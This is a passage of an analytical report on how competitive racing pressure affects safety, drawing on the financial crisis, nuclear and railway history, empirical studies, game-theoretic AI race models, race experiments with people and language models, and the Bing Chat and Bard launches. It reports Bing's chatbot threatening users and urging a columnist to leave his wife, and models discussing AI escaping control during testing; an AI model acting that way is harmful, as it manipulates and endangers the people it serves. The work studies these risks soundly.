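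Competition also played a part, which they do not spell out. The banks that created the products paid for the ratings, so an agency with strict standards could lose business to a more generous one. The official US inquiry reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top grade in 2006. In July 2007 Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, said of lending for company takeovers, "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Prince could see that the lending might end badly, but thought Citigroup could not stop while its rivals continued.

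The closest parallel with AI is probably in testing. A developer that pays outside testers and can choose among them may end up with lenient ones. Kroll and colleagues describe something similar inside Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test that showed the bank would be in trouble if interest rates rose, then changed important assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

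The financial crisis fits less well as a model of catastrophe. It spread because banks had lent to one another and owned the same assets, whereas a single AI system might do great damage without such links. Governments could also stop the panic by lending money or guaranteeing debts, but they would have no equivalent remedy for an engineered pandemic.

### The arms race and the railway timetables

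The United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, although neither wanted the danger that resulted. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that rivals will accept a risk of extinction to avoid defeat. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". That was a guess, but it shows how much danger he thought his government had accepted.

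They also give an invented example. A military leader thinks that giving AI more control over weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, but that holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. The 2013 race model helps to show how little it takes to accept this gamble. Count victory as 1, extinction as 0 and defeat as 1 − e, where e is the leader's enmity towards the rival. If the new weapons guarantee victory unless they cause extinction, building them is worth 0.9. Holding back is worth

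0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (1 − e) = 1 − 0.99e

Building is therefore better whenever e is more than about 0.1, meaning that the leader considers defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. If the rival also builds and each side then has an even chance of winning, the threshold rises only to about 0.19.

History offers some support for this reasoning. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, a scientist on the American bomb project calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Organizational Risks* reports that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, thought the calculation was probably wrong, and that the team kept debating it until the day of the test, which went ahead anyway. But the physicists could work the problem out from known laws, which AI developers cannot yet do for the risks that worry them.

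The bomb project also shows that a race can continue after the threat that prompted it has gone. American and British leaders had feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The work continued for other purposes. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful. The belief that rivals are close may be enough to keep a race going, whether or not it is true.

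The comparison with the nuclear arms race has several limits. A country that came second could still deter an attack, so coming first was worth less than writers on AI often assume it would be in an AI race. Governments owned the weapons and had no customers to please. Bombs need rare materials and large factories, whereas AI models are computer files, which are easy to copy. Most importantly, the greatest danger from a nuclear weapon comes when somebody uses it, or believes that an enemy has, whereas an AI system might escape control while its developer is still testing it. The arms race is good evidence that governments will take terrible risks when they feel threatened, but weaker evidence about how companies behave.

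The railways of 1914, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite, differ in that the trains worked as intended. *War by Time-Table* (1969), by the historian A. J. P. Taylor, is the best-known version of the argument that railway timetables helped bring on the war. A country that mobilised late might lose, and one that had begun mobilising could not easily stop or change direction.

On 1 August 1914 the German emperor hoped that Britain and France might stay out of the war, and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the plan had taken a year to prepare. Barbara Tuchman reports in *The Guns of August* (1962) that a German railway general was so offended that he later wrote a book to prove it could have been done. According to his charts, four of the seven armies could have been in the east by 15 August. In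 *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991), the historian Marc Trachtenberg objected more broadly, arguing that political leaders understood what mobilisation would mean and had not lost control of events.

If these critics are right, the railways were more flexible than the generals, and the trouble was having only one plan. The analogy then supports the no-fault claim less directly, because people had chosen to leave themselves no alternative. It may still describe a real danger. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "flash war", in which automated defences on both sides respond to a false alarm faster than people can intervene. Their precedent is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes. Prices soon recovered, partly because an exchange in Chicago automatically halted trading in one important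 contract for five seconds. That safeguard worked because the exchange had authority over everyone trading there, whereas no equivalent body stands between two hostile armies.

### What happens when researchers measure the pressure

Case histories can show that pressure came before a disaster. To find out how much difference the pressure made, researchers need many comparable projects, some under more pressure than others, and a few fields have them.

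Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when the work took place and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive, and called this prediction the structure's potential. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

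The high-potential structures were 60% more likely to be part of a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle of the field to about the 24th percentile.

Important proteins may simply be harder to work on, which could also explain why their structures are worse. Hill and Stein addressed this in several ways. Adjusting for complexity made little difference. They also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to add a wide variety of structures to the archive, and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as much on high-potential proteins, but it fell less. In the 2024 draft of the paper, Hill and Stein also compared human proteins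 with those of other species. The human ones attracted more competition and were slightly less complex, yet their structures were over 0.2 standard deviations worse. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Hill and Stein's study is the strongest evidence that racing itself lowers quality, but it concerns the accuracy of research, and the damage was mostly repairable. Later teams improved the poor structures, usually by running a new experiment, and Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can likewise fix many faults by releasing a better version, but the argument about catastrophe concerns the faults for which that would be too late.

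Research on drug approvals examines deadlines instead of rivals. A 1992 law required the US Food and Drug Administration to review nine out of ten drugs within a fixed time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems later. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis and found that approvals bunched up before deadlines. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month limit, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth.

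They then followed 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind were 3.3 times as high. They adjusted these figures for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs that took longer might also have been riskier from the start, so they compared the drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had taken a similar time before the law existed, and got similar results.

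The FDA disputed the 2008 findings with its own figures. CTV News reported that these showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but not enough to be statistically significant. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, later argued that the 2012 study contained clear errors in the data and left out obvious alternative explanations, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once these were corrected. Safety withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs can greatly change the result. It seems well established that the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, but much less certain that they made the decisions worse.

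Two other studies help separate kinds of commercial pressure. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents later, especially the smaller ones. This fits the story of Bhopal, but it is evidence about shortage of money, which can have many causes besides competition.

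Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) measured competition more directly in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysing 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted prices, so leniency was one of the few things a garage could offer. This leniency benefited drivers but exposed other people to more pollution.

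That last study may be the most relevant to AI, because it shows the effect of competition when the buyer does not bear the harm. An airline passenger wants a safe flight, so a dangerous airline may lose business, but a driver with a dirty engine wants to pass the test. An AI customer is like the passenger when, for instance, a mistake would ruin the customer's own work, and like the driver when a model's safeguards mainly protect strangers.

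### Where competition did not prevent safety

Commercial aviation is the best counterexample to a simple link between competition and danger. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, and airlines began to compete much harder, but accident rates continued to fall. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person, although airlines continued to compete on price.

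Competition alone did not make flying safe. The government still set safety rules and could ground an airline that broke them. Every serious accident led to a public investigation, and pilots could report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. Kroll and colleagues say that aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and finance changed when companies recognised that their survival depended on the safety of their practices. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, so each has an interest in its rivals' safety.

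AI companies could build similar institutions, but aviation took decades to build them, and engineers learned much of what they know from crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. This way of learning would not protect against an accident from which humanity could not recover.

The software industry has its own example in site reliability engineering, which Google developed to keep its services running and many large internet companies now practise. Managers decide in advance how much failure they will tolerate over a given period. If a service uses up that "error budget", its team is supposed to delay new features until the service is reliable again. Competitive companies thus accept a rule that slows them down. But as Kroll and colleagues point out, these companies have a strong business reason to avoid downtime and lost data, and senior managers can still overrule the engineers.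 The method works for failures that customers notice at once, but a company would have less reason to restrict itself over a danger that customers cannot see.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that governments can sometimes change the incentives for a whole industry. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases that companies around the world made for use in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. No company or country could solve the problem by stopping alone. The treaty set limits that later amendments tightened, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has almost ended.

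Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a reason for hope. They say such agreements need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish those who cross them. The protocol had all four. It named the chemicals and set dates for cutting them. Scientists could measure the gases in the air, and in 2018 they noticed unexpected emissions, which other researchers traced partly to eastern China. Members also restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

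An agreement on AI would be harder to reach on every point. People still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and nobody can detect a training run by sampling the air. Companies would also have less financial reason to support an agreement. DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, came to support international limits and could expect to sell the substitutes, whereas a treaty to slow AI would require companies to give up some of the progress they compete on. Such agreements also don't always last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example, ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

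### The projects nobody investigates

Writers on AI usually choose their analogies from famous disasters, which can make pressure look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and investigators find that 9 of the 10 were rushed. If 900 of the 1,000 projects were rushed, then 1% of the rushed projects failed and so did 1% of the others, so haste made no difference. If only 300 were rushed, 3% of them failed compared with about 0.14% of the rest, and haste was associated with 21 times the risk. The disaster reports would be identical in both cases, so we can't distinguish them without knowing how many of the successful projects were rushed.

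Investigators also know the outcome. Almost any large project has a deadline, a rival or a budget problem, and after an accident these look like causes. If Challenger had landed safely, few people would now remember NASA's launch schedule for 1986.

Some rushed projects did go well. In 2020 several companies raced to produce a COVID-19 vaccine, with enormous rewards for finishing early. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. The companies saved time by overlapping stages of work normally done one after another, and by making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They still ran trials on tens of thousands of people, because regulators would not have approved a vaccine without them. Billions of people have since had these vaccines, and serious side effects have been rare.

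The record can also mislead in the other direction, because some of the apparent successes may have been lucky. Kroll and colleagues note that the absence of harmful failures doesn't prove a system safe. This problem is greatest for the worst risks, since nobody would survive to study an arms race that ended in extinction.

The studies of proteins, drugs, airlines and garages largely avoid selection bias because their data include the many cases in which nothing went wrong. Such data exist because the harms these studies measure are fairly common and limited in size. Researchers have no comparable data on catastrophes, so the evidence that pressure lowers quality is strongest for the kinds of harm that matter least to the argument about AI catastrophe.

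## Later race models and experiments, 2019 to 2026

Researchers cannot observe many AI races and count how many end in catastrophe, so they have kept using mathematical models and, since 2024, have also run experiments in which people play a simplified race for money. In the 2013 model, each team chose its level of safety once. In later models, developers may copy successful rivals, change speed during the race, or share a risk that each of them adds to, which changes some of the conclusions.

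### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not*, a 2019 model by The Anh Han and three colleagues, describes a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. Unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but may suffer a setback and lose everything. In a short race, the final prize outweighs any income along the way, so the outcome depends on how much faster unsafe developers are (s) and how likely they are to suffer a setback (p).

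Two developers of the same type each win half the time. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), an unsafe pair finishes sooner, but the winner loses its prize to a setback with probability p. The safe pair earns more on average if p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the finish, so safety spreads through the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%.

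Rules that enforce safety therefore help developers as a group when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78% most developers would be careful anyway, and below 33% they would lose more from the delay than they gained by avoiding setbacks. In long races, where income along the way matters more, Han and colleagues found conditions in which developers would have gained from taking more risk. These thresholds are based only on the developers' own gains and losses, so harm to the public would justify regulation at lower levels of risk.

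### When rivals can slow down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without a regulator. Safety research advances at a steady speed that neither firm controls. Each firm can develop at any speed up to a maximum, which is faster than safety research, and can change its speed at any time. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm is level with safety research or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead, a disaster may happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing generally means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In this model, it means developing exactly as fast as safety research advances.

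A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit of its rival's. If safety research moves at a fraction g of the maximum speed, racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. When both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens counts the full (1 − g)α as its gain from racing. The outcome depends on how these two amounts compare with the danger, which is the rate at which disaster strikes when the leader is ahead of safety research.

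With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is the same however far ahead the leader is, the formulas give these values to each firm, as multiples of its initial profits:

| Danger | Both race | Both pace | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

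At a danger of 0.3, both firms do better by racing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and neither firm would want an agreement not to race. But they count only their own lost profits. If the danger is too high for the public, only someone outside the industry would have a reason to slow them down.

At 0.8, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. They can sustain pacing by both promising to race forever if either stops pacing. At 1.2, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader's position alone determines the danger.

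In this model, higher risk, faster safety research and more patient owners therefore all make cooperation easier. But the firms have to start in time, because an AI model that is already ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause. If the research would take too long to catch up, the firms do better to keep racing. At a danger of 0.8, they will wait only if safety research can catch up in less time than a firm at full speed would need to raise its profits by about a fifth.

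Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm's new models earn money, create risk and become visible to its rival only after a delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build up a lead before the rival responds, and keep it. With the same numbers and a danger of 0.8, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than the time a firm at full speed needs to double its profits. At a danger of 0.6, the delay must be less than a quarter of that time. Pacing can last with any delay if the danger is above the upper cutoff, but fails even with a very short delay if the danger is below the lower one.

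Knowing early what a rival is building therefore helps both firms hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as the testing organisation METR, could provide this knowledge. It would help most in the middle range of danger, but the model does not show where real developers fall on that scale.

### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. Two countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each country and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

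Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Suppose V is 100, π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 200. Deploying first is worth −60 and coming second is worth −100, so deploying is better by 40. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −960 and −1,000, still a difference of 40. Tan calls the range of values where countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

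A country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it gives its rival's system only a 30% chance of being safe, deploying first is better by 80 when D is 200, and by 440 when D is 2,000. The people who worry most about disaster may therefore race hardest if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to go first, which disappears for both countries as the second country's share approaches half.

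The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys, in which case both would get 0, much better than −60. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one country waits, the other will deploy at the same moment with the same chance of success. One country's restraint then cannot prevent a disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down may lead its rival to slow down too, and danger then does deter racing. Tan also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. That model covers the period before the race starts, when each side can still choose whether to enter.

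The disagreement is therefore mostly about what rivals would do if one of them held back. A developer that says it must race because others will is making Tan's assumption, and whether that assumption is right depends on how its rivals would respond. The finding by Roussel and colleagues about distrust between states also supports this.

### What the prize adds to the danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and arriving early improves a developer's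 odds of winning it. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% when all three are tied.

Gan asks what would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. The benefit is a lower cumulative hazard, a running total of danger that reaches 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75%. But the delay also reduces the value of the developer's future income by 0.25% through ordinary discounting and by another 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize.

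If all three developers slow down together, their odds stay the same, so a month's delay is worth accepting whenever it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A developer that slows down alone loses 2.75% and achieves only a third of the reduction in hazard, since the other two remain as dangerous as before. It will therefore slow down only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

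Gan then separately removes the two sources of haste, the prize for arriving early and the hazard externality. The externality arises because each developer bears only a third of the danger its speed adds.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to the end | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
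| Race without the prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The figure of 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The prize and the externality multiply each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private advantage of speed. This makes their separate contributions hard to determine. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if the externality has already been removed. The average of the two is 65%.

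The common rule in the table is close to a halt. Developers would use less than a thousandth of their computing power for capability research, and would still finish mainly because Gan assumes that this power keeps doubling every six months. A rule that could delay completion by at most 12 months would, at best, reduce the risk from 75% to 47%. The 69-month timeline is the one that suits the developers, since the calculation leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and the benefits of better AI to customers.

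In the model, each developer races harder when there are more developers. Two developers would take 27.7 months, with a 53% risk, and four would take 14.6 months, with an 81% risk. The four would also serve no customers, which is possible only because the model leaves out income from customers.

### How much depends on the 75%

The 75% probability of catastrophe is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18 months, from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the strength of the competition for the prize so that the model would produce this result. So only the figures for the other cases are results. Gan also reports what happens if the probability at full speed is 25%:

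| Full-speed probability of catastrophe | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Months under racing | 18 | 18 |
| Months under a common rule | 69 | 48 |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Fall in hazard that justifies a month's delay when racing | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Share of the gap due to the prize (average of both orders) | 65% | 44% |

(The 48 months again come from Gan's formula.)

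At 25%, a common rule still slows development a great deal, but it prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, and the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the prize does. Below about 12%, developers would race even without the prize. They would spend at least half their computing power on research simply because they discount the future and bear only part of the danger. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those surveys asked a broader question, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that developers may be racing for a simpler reason: they think the danger is small.

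This weakens the claim that competition for the prize drives the race. Gan assumes that companies go very fast despite a very high risk, and infers that strong competition must be pushing them. Measurements of how much a few months' lead is worth to an AI company would be a better basis for the claim.

### Restraint, open publication and audits

Gan uses the 75% scenario to compare several remedies. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by one developer by speeding up. A voluntary pledge by all three would fail because each could gain by breaking it.

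That last result depends on Gan's simplifying assumption that each developer fixes, for the whole period, the share of computing power it spends on research. Developers therefore cannot punish a rival for breaking a pledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that the threat of a renewed race can keep developers to a pledge when the danger is high enough and cheating is detected quickly.

More surprisingly, if all the developers in the model publish their capability findings immediately, they slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. None can get ahead, so none gains an advantage by hurrying. Each developer's research brings all three closer to the finish and raises the shared danger in the same proportion, so each weighs speed against danger as the industry as a whole would.

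Real publication would fall well short of this. A delay of a few months would restore some of the advantage, companies could keep their best research secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever the others published. The model also considers only the danger of losing control over AI. Gan does not count the risk that published findings could help people build weapons.

In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed and does not change the value of a lead. If the audits made every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, developers would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same spending on safety would reduce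 it to 4%.

If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would offset between 26% and 34% of the gain by going faster. Rasmussen described the same kind of adaptation in drivers with anti-lock brakes. A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large improvement, and the model doesn't cover how well audits work in practice. Gan's conclusion applies only to audits that can't block a release, since those that can would also affect speed.

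### People play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race for technological supremacy. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

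Unsafe choices also created a private risk. A winner or tied player, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game, including the prize. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of a setback.

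Even a careful person might find a little unsafe play tempting. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 when it is 90%.

Of 471 people recruited, 338 contributed to the main analysis, with 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, who later gave the same game to language models, also report what an evolutionary model of the game predicts at its main settings:

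| Maximum private risk | People | Unsafe choices | Evolutionary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People responded to risk far less sharply than the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and people who had chosen riskier gambles beforehand were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10% than at the higher levels, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how the first participants behaved.

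The clearest other pattern was that people responded to their opponents' choices. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The effect was smaller in more detailed versions but remained statistically significant.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant in one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe seemed to show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The effect may be real, but confirming it would require a new experiment designed to test it.

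Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group of people playing without one. It gives some evidence about how people behave during a race, but none about whether racing makes them less careful.

### Language models play the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%.

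Players with similar averages can play very differently. The researchers sorted human and model games into eleven common patterns of moves. People used all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the distance between the players. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10% and 54% of the time when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the risk.

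The models also responded strongly to instructions. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. For GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, this effect was far larger than that of changing the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 responded at least as strongly to the risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when it was low and almost never when it was high. If companies ever let AI agents make such decisions, the wording of the instructions could matter as much as the level of risk, or more for some models.

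It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37% of those that asked it to work out the current state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. This is weak evidence of how today's much stronger models would do, but it shows that a model can make plausible moves without keeping track of the game.

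### From a game to a company

In these experiments, an unsafe player risks only their own earnings, whereas in the models of Gan, Tan, and Fudenberg and Koh, one developer's disaster ruins every developer. Because the experiments leave out this hazard externality, they cannot show whether people would hold back to protect others, or whether they would decide, as in Tan's model, that holding back is pointless because the rival may cause the disaster anyway.

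A company also has engineers who can object, customers who can leave, and lawyers and regulators to worry about. Its managers may know their rivals personally and can talk to them, which the players could not do. Someone who could lose £2 in an online game has little reason to think as hard as a company that could lose its business.

The models assume that developers respond to what their rivals do, and a laboratory game can test that assumption under controlled conditions. The participants did respond to their opponents, which makes the assumption more plausible for people in general, but the size of the effect cannot be applied to companies.

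A more useful experiment would assign some people to develop alone and others to race, and a disaster would wipe out every player's earnings. It could also vary how soon each player sees the other's moves, to test the prediction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

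## What shaped the safety of deployed systems, 2023 to 2026

Many players in the race experiment took more risks after their opponents did, but they had only a few pounds at stake. Since 2023, AI companies and the US military have made similar choices about systems that millions of people use or that help to pick targets in a war. Leaks, company statements and press investigations often show what a model did and what its owner decided, but seldom why the owner decided it. A decision made just after a rival's announcement can look like a response even if it was not.

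### Bing Chat and Google's answer

Google had its LaMDA chatbot by 2021 but gave the public only limited access to it. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that Google had to move more cautiously than a small startup because it had more "reputational risk". By then, ChatGPT's success had put Google on "code red" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

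On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. It wanted to gain ground on Google by being first (Bass, 2023). The risks were known at launch. Fortune (2023) quoted an analyst who warned that day that wrong answers could damage Microsoft's reputation. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users taught it to post racist and sexist remarks. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) attributes part of the company's later lead to that failure.

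Bing's chatbot soon insulted and threatened some of its early users. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot, and on 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. The limit changed the deployed system and could work without any change to the model.

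Microsoft seems to have had at least two warnings. In November 2022, someone using a test version in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot was rude. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against moving too fast, because reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time, and that Microsoft went ahead.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He later put this down to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). An executive promoting a product has reason to play up the rivalry, so internal messages are better evidence. In April 2023 The New York Times quoted an email in which Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry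 at that moment about things the company could fix later. Schillace argued that the first company to launch a new kind of product tends to win in the long run. The email shows him urging colleagues to put speed first because of competitors, but it does not show who chose Bing's launch date or why.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. Bard's publicity contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value, as Geo News recounts in *Google BARD demo fail*. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, but an outside engineer pointed them out only about a week later. Investors can react only to mistakes they know about, and some may have sold Alphabet's shares because Google seemed to be behind.

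According to the same New York Times investigation, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried in March to stop Bard's release because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director reportedly edited their assessment to play down the risks. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks to the assessment. Google opened Bard to the public that month and called it an experiment.

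Google's change of course comes close to the comparison needed to test the release claim. The company had similar technology before and after a rival's success, but became much more willing to release it afterwards. ChatGPT threatened Google's business, but it also showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, so Google may have concluded that its earlier fears for its reputation were exaggerated. Both the threat and this reassessment probably played a part, and the memos that Google's leaders wrote during the "code red" would help show which mattered more.

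### The time allowed for testing GPT-4o

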